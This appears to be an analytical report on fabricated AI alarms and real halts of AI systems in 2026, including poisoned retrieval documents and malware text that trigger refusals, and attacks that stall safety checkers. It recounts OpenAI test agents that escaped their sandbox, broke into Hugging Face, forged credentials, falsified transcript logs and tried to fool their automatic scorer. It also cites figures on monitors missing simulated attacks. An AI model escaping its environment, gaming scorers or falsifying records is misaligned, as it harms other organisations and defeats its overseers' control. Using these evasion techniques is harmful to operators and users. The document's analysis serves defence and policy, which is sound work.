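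In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering a question. They added one document to a collection of millions to try to make the system refuse a particular question. When they aimed for a refusal on safety grounds, they succeeded for 31% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection. Models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable. Documents designed for one model seldom worked on another, and each blocked only the question it was made for.

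An attack of this kind is hard to notice because chatbots often refuse questions. Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives the user nothing to check. A company that withdrew a model after a forged warning might also look responsible, and its customers could not easily tell whether the caution was justified.

Later work made the attack take less effort. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted text that set off a model's own safeguards, and found that one text could block several questions. GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in each of two others. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) described how an attacker could train a small add-on that makes a model refuse chosen topics or groups of users, such as lawyers, and then share it on a public platform for others to install. Both papers concern models or training methods that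 predate the strongest systems of late 2026, so their success rates don't show how well these attacks would work now.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) studied the same problem in AI agents, whose actions often pass through a separate safety checker. Text planted in a web page or file could trap the checker in very long reasoning, making it up to 148 times slower in complete systems. One planted document could also delay other agents that shared the checker. The operator must then either keep the agents waiting, which means the attacker has halted them, or let them act unchecked. Some systems let actions through when the checker runs out of resources, so a dangerous action could get through too.

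Better training may ease the conflict between resisting fake warnings and heeding real ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many needless refusals to harmless cues that a model learns to associate with danger during safety training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports a training method intended to make safeguards harder to bypass. The method slightly increased needless refusals in one small model, while in the others they stayed the same or fell slightly. These results concern ordinary harmless requests, so they don't show whether such training also protects against someone deliberately imitating a real warning, which is a harder test.

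### When the honest explanation makes things worse

Safeguards also block legitimate users when nobody is attacking the AI system. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models, which dated from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software.

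The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. Part of that gap could reflect differences between the tasks, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the first group of requests without the mention of permission, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often invent them.

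Officials could likewise distrust an AI company that denies a forged warning, but unlike the models, they can request records and send someone to inspect them.

### Use by real attackers

Attackers have begun trying to trigger AI safeguards outside the laboratory. In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reported that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had hidden a decoy request about nuclear weapons in malicious software aimed at a target in Ukraine. The text did nothing when the software ran and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further before it reached the harmful part.

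This is direct evidence that a state-aligned group has tried to use an AI system's caution against the people relying on it. But the group was trying to get one file past one scanner, which is far less than forcing a shutdown, and WeLiveSecurity does not report that the trick worked.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced text meant to mislead AI scanners through 84 samples of malicious software from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. Some of them imitated danger, and others told the scanner that the file was harmless. Defenders can search for this text because an AI scanner has to be able to read it.

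Planted text alone was less effective against a newer model. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified planted text, including text about weapons, as irrelevant or manipulative in all seven tests. But it refused to help when the file contained functions that worked like real malicious software. An attacker could therefore still stop the model by building something with dangerous features, which is closer to staging an incident than to fabricating a sign of danger. The tests were few and involved mainly one model.

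Even a failed trick can take up staff time if the AI scanner passes the file to a person. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warned in August 2026 that refusals could slow or stop an investigation while the attacker completed the attack. It argued that security teams should control their own safeguards and be able to lift particular ones under authorised conditions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes investigating the July break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-source model. A team that runs such a model itself does not depend on an outside provider to keep it available.

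Older tools offer an independent way to check files. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), conventional scanners that look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour still work on files containing alarming text. They do not interpret the text as a request, so it cannot trigger a refusal.

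## Invented AI scares and campaigns against AI infrastructure

A line about nuclear weapons may make an AI scanner refuse a file, but an attacker who wanted to stop a model used by millions of people would have to frighten the people in charge of it. False stories about AI have already alarmed a wide public, and Russian and Chinese operators have secretly spread material against AI data centres. These cases are direct evidence that people invent or exaggerate AI dangers, but weaker evidence that doing so can force a shutdown, because there is no public sign that any of the stories led a government or an AI company to halt a running AI system.

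### Fake news about a data centre in Armenia

In the summer of 2026, the company Firebird was preparing to open a large AI data centre in Hrazdan, Armenia. Over two weeks, a Russian influence operation called Storm-1516 began spreading three false stories about it. ISD, which studies online manipulation, cites a German intelligence assessment that ties the operation to Russian military intelligence. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia that it attributes to Storm-1516, on subjects from assassinations to marriage scandals.

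*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report from the threat intelligence vendor Alethea, describes the first two Firebird stories. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* covers all three but uses another name for the same operation.

| First seen | Whom the fake imitated | False claim | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 24 | The news site TechCrunch | A magnitude 7.4 earthquake could soon hit the area | Low |
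| June 30 | A journalist at the news site Gizmodo | Unreliable power could make the centre unprofitable | Well below the third |
| July 7 | The Iranian military | Iran was preparing to strike the centre | Over 1.6 million views |

A few days before each of the first two stories, the operators registered a web address resembling the real publication's. They posted a video there under the publication's name, and a handful of accounts already linked to the operation shared it. The checks on these stories required no knowledge of Armenia's geology or power grid. Recorded Future connected the earthquake site to earlier fakes through its stylesheet, the code that controls how a page looks. Malashenko (2026), in *Gizmodo Did NOT Publish Article About $4 Billion Firebird Datacenter In Armenia*, exposed the second story by showing that the site was only days old and that Gizmodo had never published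 the article.

The third video was not made to look like a news report, and one post accounted for more than 1.4 million of its views. The view count doesn't show how many people believed the video, or whether any of them had a say over the data centre.

The stories did not cause a shutdown. The centre was not yet running, so they could at most have delayed it or scared off investors. The first phase was due to open in July. On July 29, Armenia's technology minister expected it to start within days, according to *Minister says Firebird AI facility to open soon*, and Xinhua's *Flagship AI factory opens in Armenia* (2026) reported that it opened on August 8. Neither account attributes the short delay to the fake stories. Investors do not seem to have been scared off, since Xinhua put the expected total investment at $5 billion, compared with roughly $4 billion in Recorded Future's account.

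*Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises that the project depended on an American export licence. Officials in Washington therefore had more power to stop it than anyone who watched the videos, and they had better sources than an anonymous social media account.

### Foreign influence and American data centres

Investors and AI industry groups have also blamed foreign governments for the opposition to data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence of covert Chinese activity. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese firm that had provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the users produced short comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity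 bills. Accounts on X posted these alongside links to genuine news stories.

Most of the posts drew little or no visible response. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence operations spread. OpenAI depends on data centres and has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but this is unlikely to have led it to understate the campaign's reach.

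OpenAI also found a network of fake X accounts that had falsely claimed since late 2025 that ChatGPT had exposed their owners' data. This is closer to fabricating a sign of an AI incident, because the accounts alleged a specific failure at an AI company. OpenAI found no evidence that any genuine account with a large following had repeated the claim, and nothing suggests that anyone suspended ChatGPT over it.

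Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or roughly four a day. It also found that people in Bangladesh were running Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", which shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centres. Such pages need not involve a government. The technology news site 404 Media investigated similar pages and described a familiar scheme to earn money from advertising and links, though it could not identify the owners.

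The company Alethea warned that conditions were ripe for "material disruption" to data centre projects. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) reports asking the company what effect the foreign material had. It replied that it had not tried to measure this. Richards also found that nearly every example consisted of foreign outlets or accounts translating, reposting or reframing American journalism and research. For example, pro-Russian accounts shared thermal images of data centres that the American broadcaster PBS had filmed. Because most of this material is authentic, checking its authenticity won't stop a campaign of this kind.

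Bolder accusations have held up less well. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups believed they were tracking a barrage of bot messages driven by China and other countries. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) points out that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory of Chinese involvement have money in AI.

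Several advocacy groups published reports alleging foreign funding of protests against data centres. According to RSN's *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*, these reports mostly pointed to grants that American environmental groups had received from donors with international connections. The environmental groups typically spend only a fraction of their resources on data centres, so a grant to one of them is poor evidence that a foreign government is directing a protest.

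Most of the opposition to AI data centres can be explained without foreign influence. People worry about electricity prices, water, noise and land, and those worries cross party lines. *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of respondents, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, opposed an AI data centre where they live, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant.

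Opinion on data centres has also changed quickly. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, compares two polls by the news site Heatmap. Voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025, but by May 2026 opponents outnumbered supporters by 71% to 21%. A few posts that hardly anyone answered could not plausibly have caused such a large swing. Masley does accept that activist groups with money from a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party helped to block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry residents.

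On November 3, 2026, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, published eight days later, accepts that Chinese campaigns promoted similar positions but notes that this doesn't prove they influenced any voters. It warns that overreacting to foreign threats can weaken the industry the response is meant to protect. Discussing a separate spying allegation, CSET adds that the political usefulness of an accusation doesn't show that someone fabricated it. The same caution applies to AI alarms, since an official who rejects a warning because it would please Beijing could miss a real emergency.

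Local opponents have blocked or delayed construction of several large projects through votes and planning decisions, which left existing AI systems running. CSET notes that some critics have also used local concerns to argue for halting AI research. Halting research would be a political decision that officials could debate for months, and they would not need to believe there was an emergency to make it.

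### Moltbook and the agents that seemed to turn on people

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts declared humanity obsolete, and others seemed to be plans for a secret language. Screenshots spread worldwide, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

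The first evidence that people were behind much of this appeared within days. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site advertised. Reporters at 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

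Li published a statistical answer on February 12, fifteen days after the launch. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post in a steady rhythm. A person who tells it to post at other times disturbs that rhythm. Li measured the disturbance as

CoV = σ/μ,

where μ is the average gap between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

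Those figures describe agents, most of which posted nothing alarming. To trace the alarming posts, Li looked for the first account to post on each of six popular themes. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The abstract attributes four of the themes to accounts with irregular timing, but the detailed results support only three. The fourth theme, hostility to humans, is the most alarming, and the account that started it had a CoV of 0.88, which is in the unclear range.

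Li's argument that people wrote the hostile posts therefore relies on an outage. The site went offline for about 44 hours because of the security hole, and the agents' owners then had to log them back in.

| Theme | Share of posts before the outage | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| AI consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| "My human" (agents talking about their owners) | 17.2% | 4.4% |

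The hostile posts fell the most, as would be expected if people had been prompting them and then lost interest. But talk of "my human", a theme Li attributes to the site's instructions to agents, also fell by about three-quarters, so a sharp fall does not by itself show that people wrote the posts. The paper also contradicts itself about which accounts returned first after the outage, giving human-operated ones in one passage and automatic ones in another.

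Nobody has established how many of the alarming posts people wrote or prompted. People probably started most of the popular themes, and openly hostile posts made up less than half a percent of the total even at their peak. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another early analysis, concluded that public posts alone cannot show how much of the activity people prompted and how much came from the agents themselves. The word "autonomous" is also problematic because, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs and posting rules. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals might be following its owner's script, so a hoaxer could pass the timing test by scheduling posts.

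The leaked database came out before the statistics and was more informative because it recorded who controlled the accounts. Investigators of a similar scare would benefit from asking for ownership records before they analyse what the agents wrote.

Moltbook's operators took the site down to deal with the security breach, not to contain the agents. There is no public record of a company withdrawing a model, or a government ordering a halt, because of what the agents posted.

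### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that had learned to destroy missile sites. He said the drone scored points for destroying its targets, so it killed the human operator who sometimes refused it permission to fire. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

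The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary, and the story spread around the world at the start of June. Some retellings left out that the incident was described as a simulation. No simulation had taken place, either. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The correction came within about a day of the widest coverage.

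An officer with a relevant job told this story at a real conference, so checking the source would not have shown that it was false. Someone had to ask whether the test had taken place. The Air Force could answer that from its own records and would also have been responsible for grounding any dangerous drone, so it had no reason to act on the press reports. It is not known to have paused any programme.

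Hamilton apparently meant to illustrate a risk that researchers take seriously, and there is no evidence that he intended to deceive anyone. The retraction still gave sceptics an example to cite in response to later warnings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some people called it a publicity stunt.

### How an invented breach sets off real defences

Many organisations subscribe to threat feeds, which are constantly updated lists of suspected attackers, compromised companies and dangerous web addresses. Software gathers some of this information from public reports. If a false report enters a feed, a subscriber's security system may raise the named company's risk score and alert staff. In some organisations, the system can also cut connections without human approval.

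CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an article by two crisis consultants, illustrates the danger with three anonymous cases. In the first, a language model invented a detailed story about a data breach at a company. A reporter from a reputable outlet asked the company for comment, and within hours it was drafting statements. In the second, a news site redesigned its pages and gave old articles new dates, so automated news services presented a years-old breach as a developing story. In the third, a publication printed quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to a real security researcher.

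CyberScoop confirmed with the authors that the incidents took place. But the article describes only inquiries, meetings and press statements as effects, and doesn't mention anyone disconnecting a system in any of the three incidents. Its warning that partners might cut off a company after an invented breach is a prediction by people whose employer sells help with such crises.

AI Incident Database's *Koi Security's AI-Assisted Threat Report Allegedly Led to Blocking of MeetingTV Domains* (2026) summarises a lawsuit by MeetingTV, a video conferencing company. In December 2025 the security firm Koi, which uses AI in its research, published a report that linked MeetingTV's web address to malicious Chinese infrastructure. Security vendors and network providers then reportedly blocked MeetingTV's services. Koi later removed the reference after further checks found no evidence for the link.

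If MeetingTV's account is right, this is the closest case here to an induced shutdown, although the blocking was apparently a mistake and the service was not an AI model. Several companies blocked it separately, without an order from any central authority, but possibly all because of one report. Correcting that report might not have lifted the blocks, because each company controls its own list.

OffSeq's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* is a threat listing based on the Firebird research, which OffSeq received through AlienVault OTX, a service for sharing threat information. That research was sound, but a false report from an equally trusted publisher could spread the same way. If that report listed the addresses customers use to reach an AI model, their security software might block access while the model kept running. The AI company would then have to persuade each security vendor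 to remove the entry, even though no halting authority had considered the evidence.

### From a scare to a shutdown

The size of the audience mattered less than who was in it. Firebird opened despite more than a million views of an invented Iranian threat, while a specialist report allegedly got MeetingTV cut off because its readers included companies that could block web addresses. A forged AI incident would also have to reach people who could shut the AI down.

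In several of the scares, the authorities also had no obvious system to shut down. Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of people, and the Air Force's drone did not exist. A false claim about one named model would identify a specific system to shut down.

These stories are known to be false or doubtful because somebody investigated them. If a faked emergency had led to a halt and nobody had discovered the fake, people would still believe the emergency was real. The lack of a known success is therefore some evidence that such attacks are difficult, but it doesn't prove that none has worked.

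## Real halts of AI systems and the evidence behind them

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over one reported flaw. In July OpenAI stopped part of its own research because its agents had broken into another company. Nobody has shown that either alarm was fabricated. The two cases are therefore direct evidence of how much proof a halt takes, but only indirect evidence of what a forger could have done in the same circumstances. In a smaller case, people deliberately triggered the safety stops of robotaxis.

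### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the government became involved by coincidence. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on another subject on June 11 and mentioned the flaw. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

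At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What those companies had found themselves isn't public, and Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one suspected bypass. If all the callers were passing on the same finding, officials had only one piece of evidence, though they could have taken the calls as corroboration.

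The two sides disagree about what happened next. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Decoder reported instead that the 90-minute deadline followed the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., about a day after Jassy's warning. At that point the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the flaw.

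#### Whether the concern held up

It is not public whether government testers reproduced the flaw before the order. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that other public models could match the reported result. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes wider tests that support this. Several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

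Anthropic wanted its models back, so its tests need outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, provided some after reading the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. An administration official replied that no other model reached the level of Mythos. That doesn't explain why a result weaker models could reproduce was dangerous, although officials may have worried about what else the same method could unlock.

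The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* also cites the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the method. The basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, the government had a stronger case than the published evidence suggests.

The alarm was true in the narrow sense that the method did get past a safeguard. Judging by the public evidence, though, the method gave attackers little that they couldn't already get from other models. Officials seem to have overestimated the loss that the halt would prevent (L in the earlier calculation).

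The most useful check, comparing Fable 5 with other models, took Anthropic less than a day, but the halt lasted 18 days. The company's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14, and by June 16 the talks were at an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

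Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. A weak alarm can therefore do harm that continues after the halt ends, and an attacker who caused the alarm would keep part of the gain.

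#### Why officials believed the warning

Sacks called the source of the warning a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. A stranger with the same report would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary within a day. A forger would therefore do better to deceive a trusted company than to write to the government directly, and the company might pass on the false evidence in good faith.

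Some officials were also ready to believe it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the government approved a list of organisations allowed to use Mythos, Anthropic had also added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The flaw may have given officials a reason to take a step that some of them already favoured.

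There was no agreed scale for judging how serious such a flaw was, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on how far it took an attacker beyond existing tools. Congressman Ted Lieu used the June episode to argue for his shutdown bill, saying that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule whose only options were inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

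### The Hugging Face break-in

In the July case, the danger was real, and OpenAI missed it for weeks. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. They began leaving notes for each other there, then used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

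The timeline below combines OpenAI's August account with three others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's side, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What people understood |
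|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet despite the restrictions | One OpenAI team notices |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to agents using a message board and let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory | Security staff start to repair it, and the later rebuild wipes the message board as a side effect |
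| July 8 | Agents create a new message board | OpenAI has resumed its hacking evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out | OpenAI doesn't know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told the police | It doesn't know which model was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It is asking, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
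| July 19 | A tool reports unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and announces it | The public learns who was responsible |

The June 27 alert was accurate, and the staff who received it correctly identified the cause but misjudged how much it mattered. Stopping one internal evaluation that day would have caused little disruption, but OpenAI did not begin stopping one until 22 days later, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

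From July 16 to July 20, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not which one. Hugging Face thought it could be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone could download. A government that wanted to halt the responsible model could not have identified it. While attribution is uncertain like this, a forger could plant evidence against a model of their choice. The forger would only need to fake the attribution, because the attack would be real, and the accused company would have to prove that its model was not involved. In this case, OpenAI settled the question from its own records within about a day of having a reason to look.

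#### What the first account got wrong

OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that a pre-release model had taken part and that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. A week later it corrected its description of the model, saying it was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

The earlier account of the agents' motive stood for five weeks, until Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) corrected it on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and they mainly wanted to learn how it worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The break-in was just as serious, but the correction changed what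 OpenAI had to fix, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. During six days at OpenAI, they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and 700 of them had joined the attack.

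Wijk and colleagues were not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response. They took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues describe their AI assistants as often unreliable. The investigation is strong evidence that the attack happened as described, but weaker evidence that OpenAI found everything.

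Agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. An agent could make it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer, and the steps for setting up the trick remained visible. Still, a company that uses its logs to refute an accusation may have to show that its own AI didn't alter them.

The agents also stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, so a valid signature is not conclusive evidence either. Hugging Face's own record of more than 17,000 actions gave investigators a second source, but the agents had broken into that company's systems too. Records from a network operator whose systems the agents had never entered would be a better independent source.

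### A real incident that some people called a stunt

People immediately claimed that OpenAI had staged the incident for publicity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch". Willison (2026) linked to a commentary whose title asked whether this was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had staged the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and reported it to the police five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Outside investigators later read the agents' messages, and OpenAI published a record of the warnings it had missed. Those who suspected a stunt argued that OpenAI profits when its models look powerful. Platformer's writer called the theory ridiculous, and disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

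Security experts mostly made a different complaint. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the hacker Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He accepted that the break-in had happened but accused OpenAI of running dangerous models recklessly. A casual reader could easily mistake criticism of the announcement for doubt about the attack.

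The stunt theory spread only after the attack was over, so it didn't delay a halt. It also didn't prevent two congressmen from introducing a shutdown bill on July 23. During an emergency, the same theory could do harm if officials waited to make sure a company wasn't fooling them. An attacker who wanted officials to miss an emergency could encourage those doubts without forging anything.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) explicitly rejects the claim that OpenAI arranged the break-in. She objects that the company described its own failure of control as proof of its models' capability. She argues that this description steers legislators towards kill switches, when the incident called for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, and liability for harm to other companies.

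The reports that came out four weeks later partly support her. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations, and its staff had missed several warnings. A shutdown law would not have helped, since OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but didn't realise it needed to. The reports give less support to her statement that "someone left the door open", because the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about.

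It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI's wording influenced Congress, because the break-in would have alarmed legislators however the company described it. But she identifies a way to cause an unnecessary halt by exaggerating a real incident instead of faking one.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On June 27, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the procedure the company published in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must stop unless they have a reason to continue.

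The procedure begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects the activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause should follow within about an hour of the first sign if both targets are met.

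OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. In ten trials, Anthropic's monitoring never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. The absence of an alert is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong, and a company that cites it to deny a forged accusation may not convince anyone.

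OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. This would help against agents that can do a lot of damage in half an hour, but it would also remove the people who might notice that the evidence was false. A limited form of automatic stopping already applies to customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that monitors will stop potentially unauthorised activity by its Astra models and may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task just stops.

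Someone who planted alarming text where an Astra agent would read it might be able to stop the agent's work, as researchers did with simulated robots. OpenAI has not reported such an attack. Stopping one task would do little harm, but thousands of agents can read the same web page. OpenAI would then need to recognise that the alerts had a common source, or it might mistake them for a widespread failure of the model.

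### Robotaxis that stopped for a cone

In the summer of 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, which were asking California's regulators to let them expand. Each car stopped and usually stayed there until somebody removed the cone.

This is direct evidence that people will use an AI system's caution to stop it. The protesters published videos of what they were doing and didn't try to convince anyone that the cars had gone out of control. They had to reach each car in person, and a passer-by could undo the halt in seconds. The regulators approved the expansion that August anyway.

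California ordered a much larger stop on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

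This trigger would have been hard to fabricate because police officers were on the scene. It is easier to imagine someone staging it by moving barriers or signs so that the cars entered a closed road. The video would be authentic, so investigators would have to ask who had set up the barriers and signs as well as what the cars had done.

### How the halts compare

| Halt | Trigger | Was the danger real? | Time from warning to halt | What stopped | When it resumed |
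|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Amazon's report of a bypass | The bypass worked, but its severity is disputed | About a day | Two models, for every user | After 18 days |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Alerts about agents inside its network | Yes | 22 days from the June 27 alert | Evaluations and some training | After two weeks for some training, on August 28 for a large run |
| Robotaxis, 2023 | A cone on the hood | No | Almost at once | One car | When somebody removed the cone |
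| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entering a closed freeway | Yes, though Waymo reported no injuries | Waymo's pause followed the state's ban | Driverless freeway rides | City rides never stopped |

The strength of the evidence did not determine the size of the halt. The public lost access to Fable 5, and a small group of approved partners lost access to Mythos 5, because of a disputed flaw. A proven attack on another company interrupted only OpenAI's internal work, and OpenAI says its products stayed available throughout. Part of the difference is reasonable, since OpenAI could lock away an experimental model without affecting customers, whereas the public was already using Fable 5.

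It also mattered who ordered each halt. OpenAI could see its own systems and stop individual workloads, while the Commerce Department depended on what companies told it and used a power that led to a worldwide shutdown. An outside attacker would therefore have a better chance with a government than with an operator, because a government has less evidence to check a forgery against and fewer ways to order a small halt.

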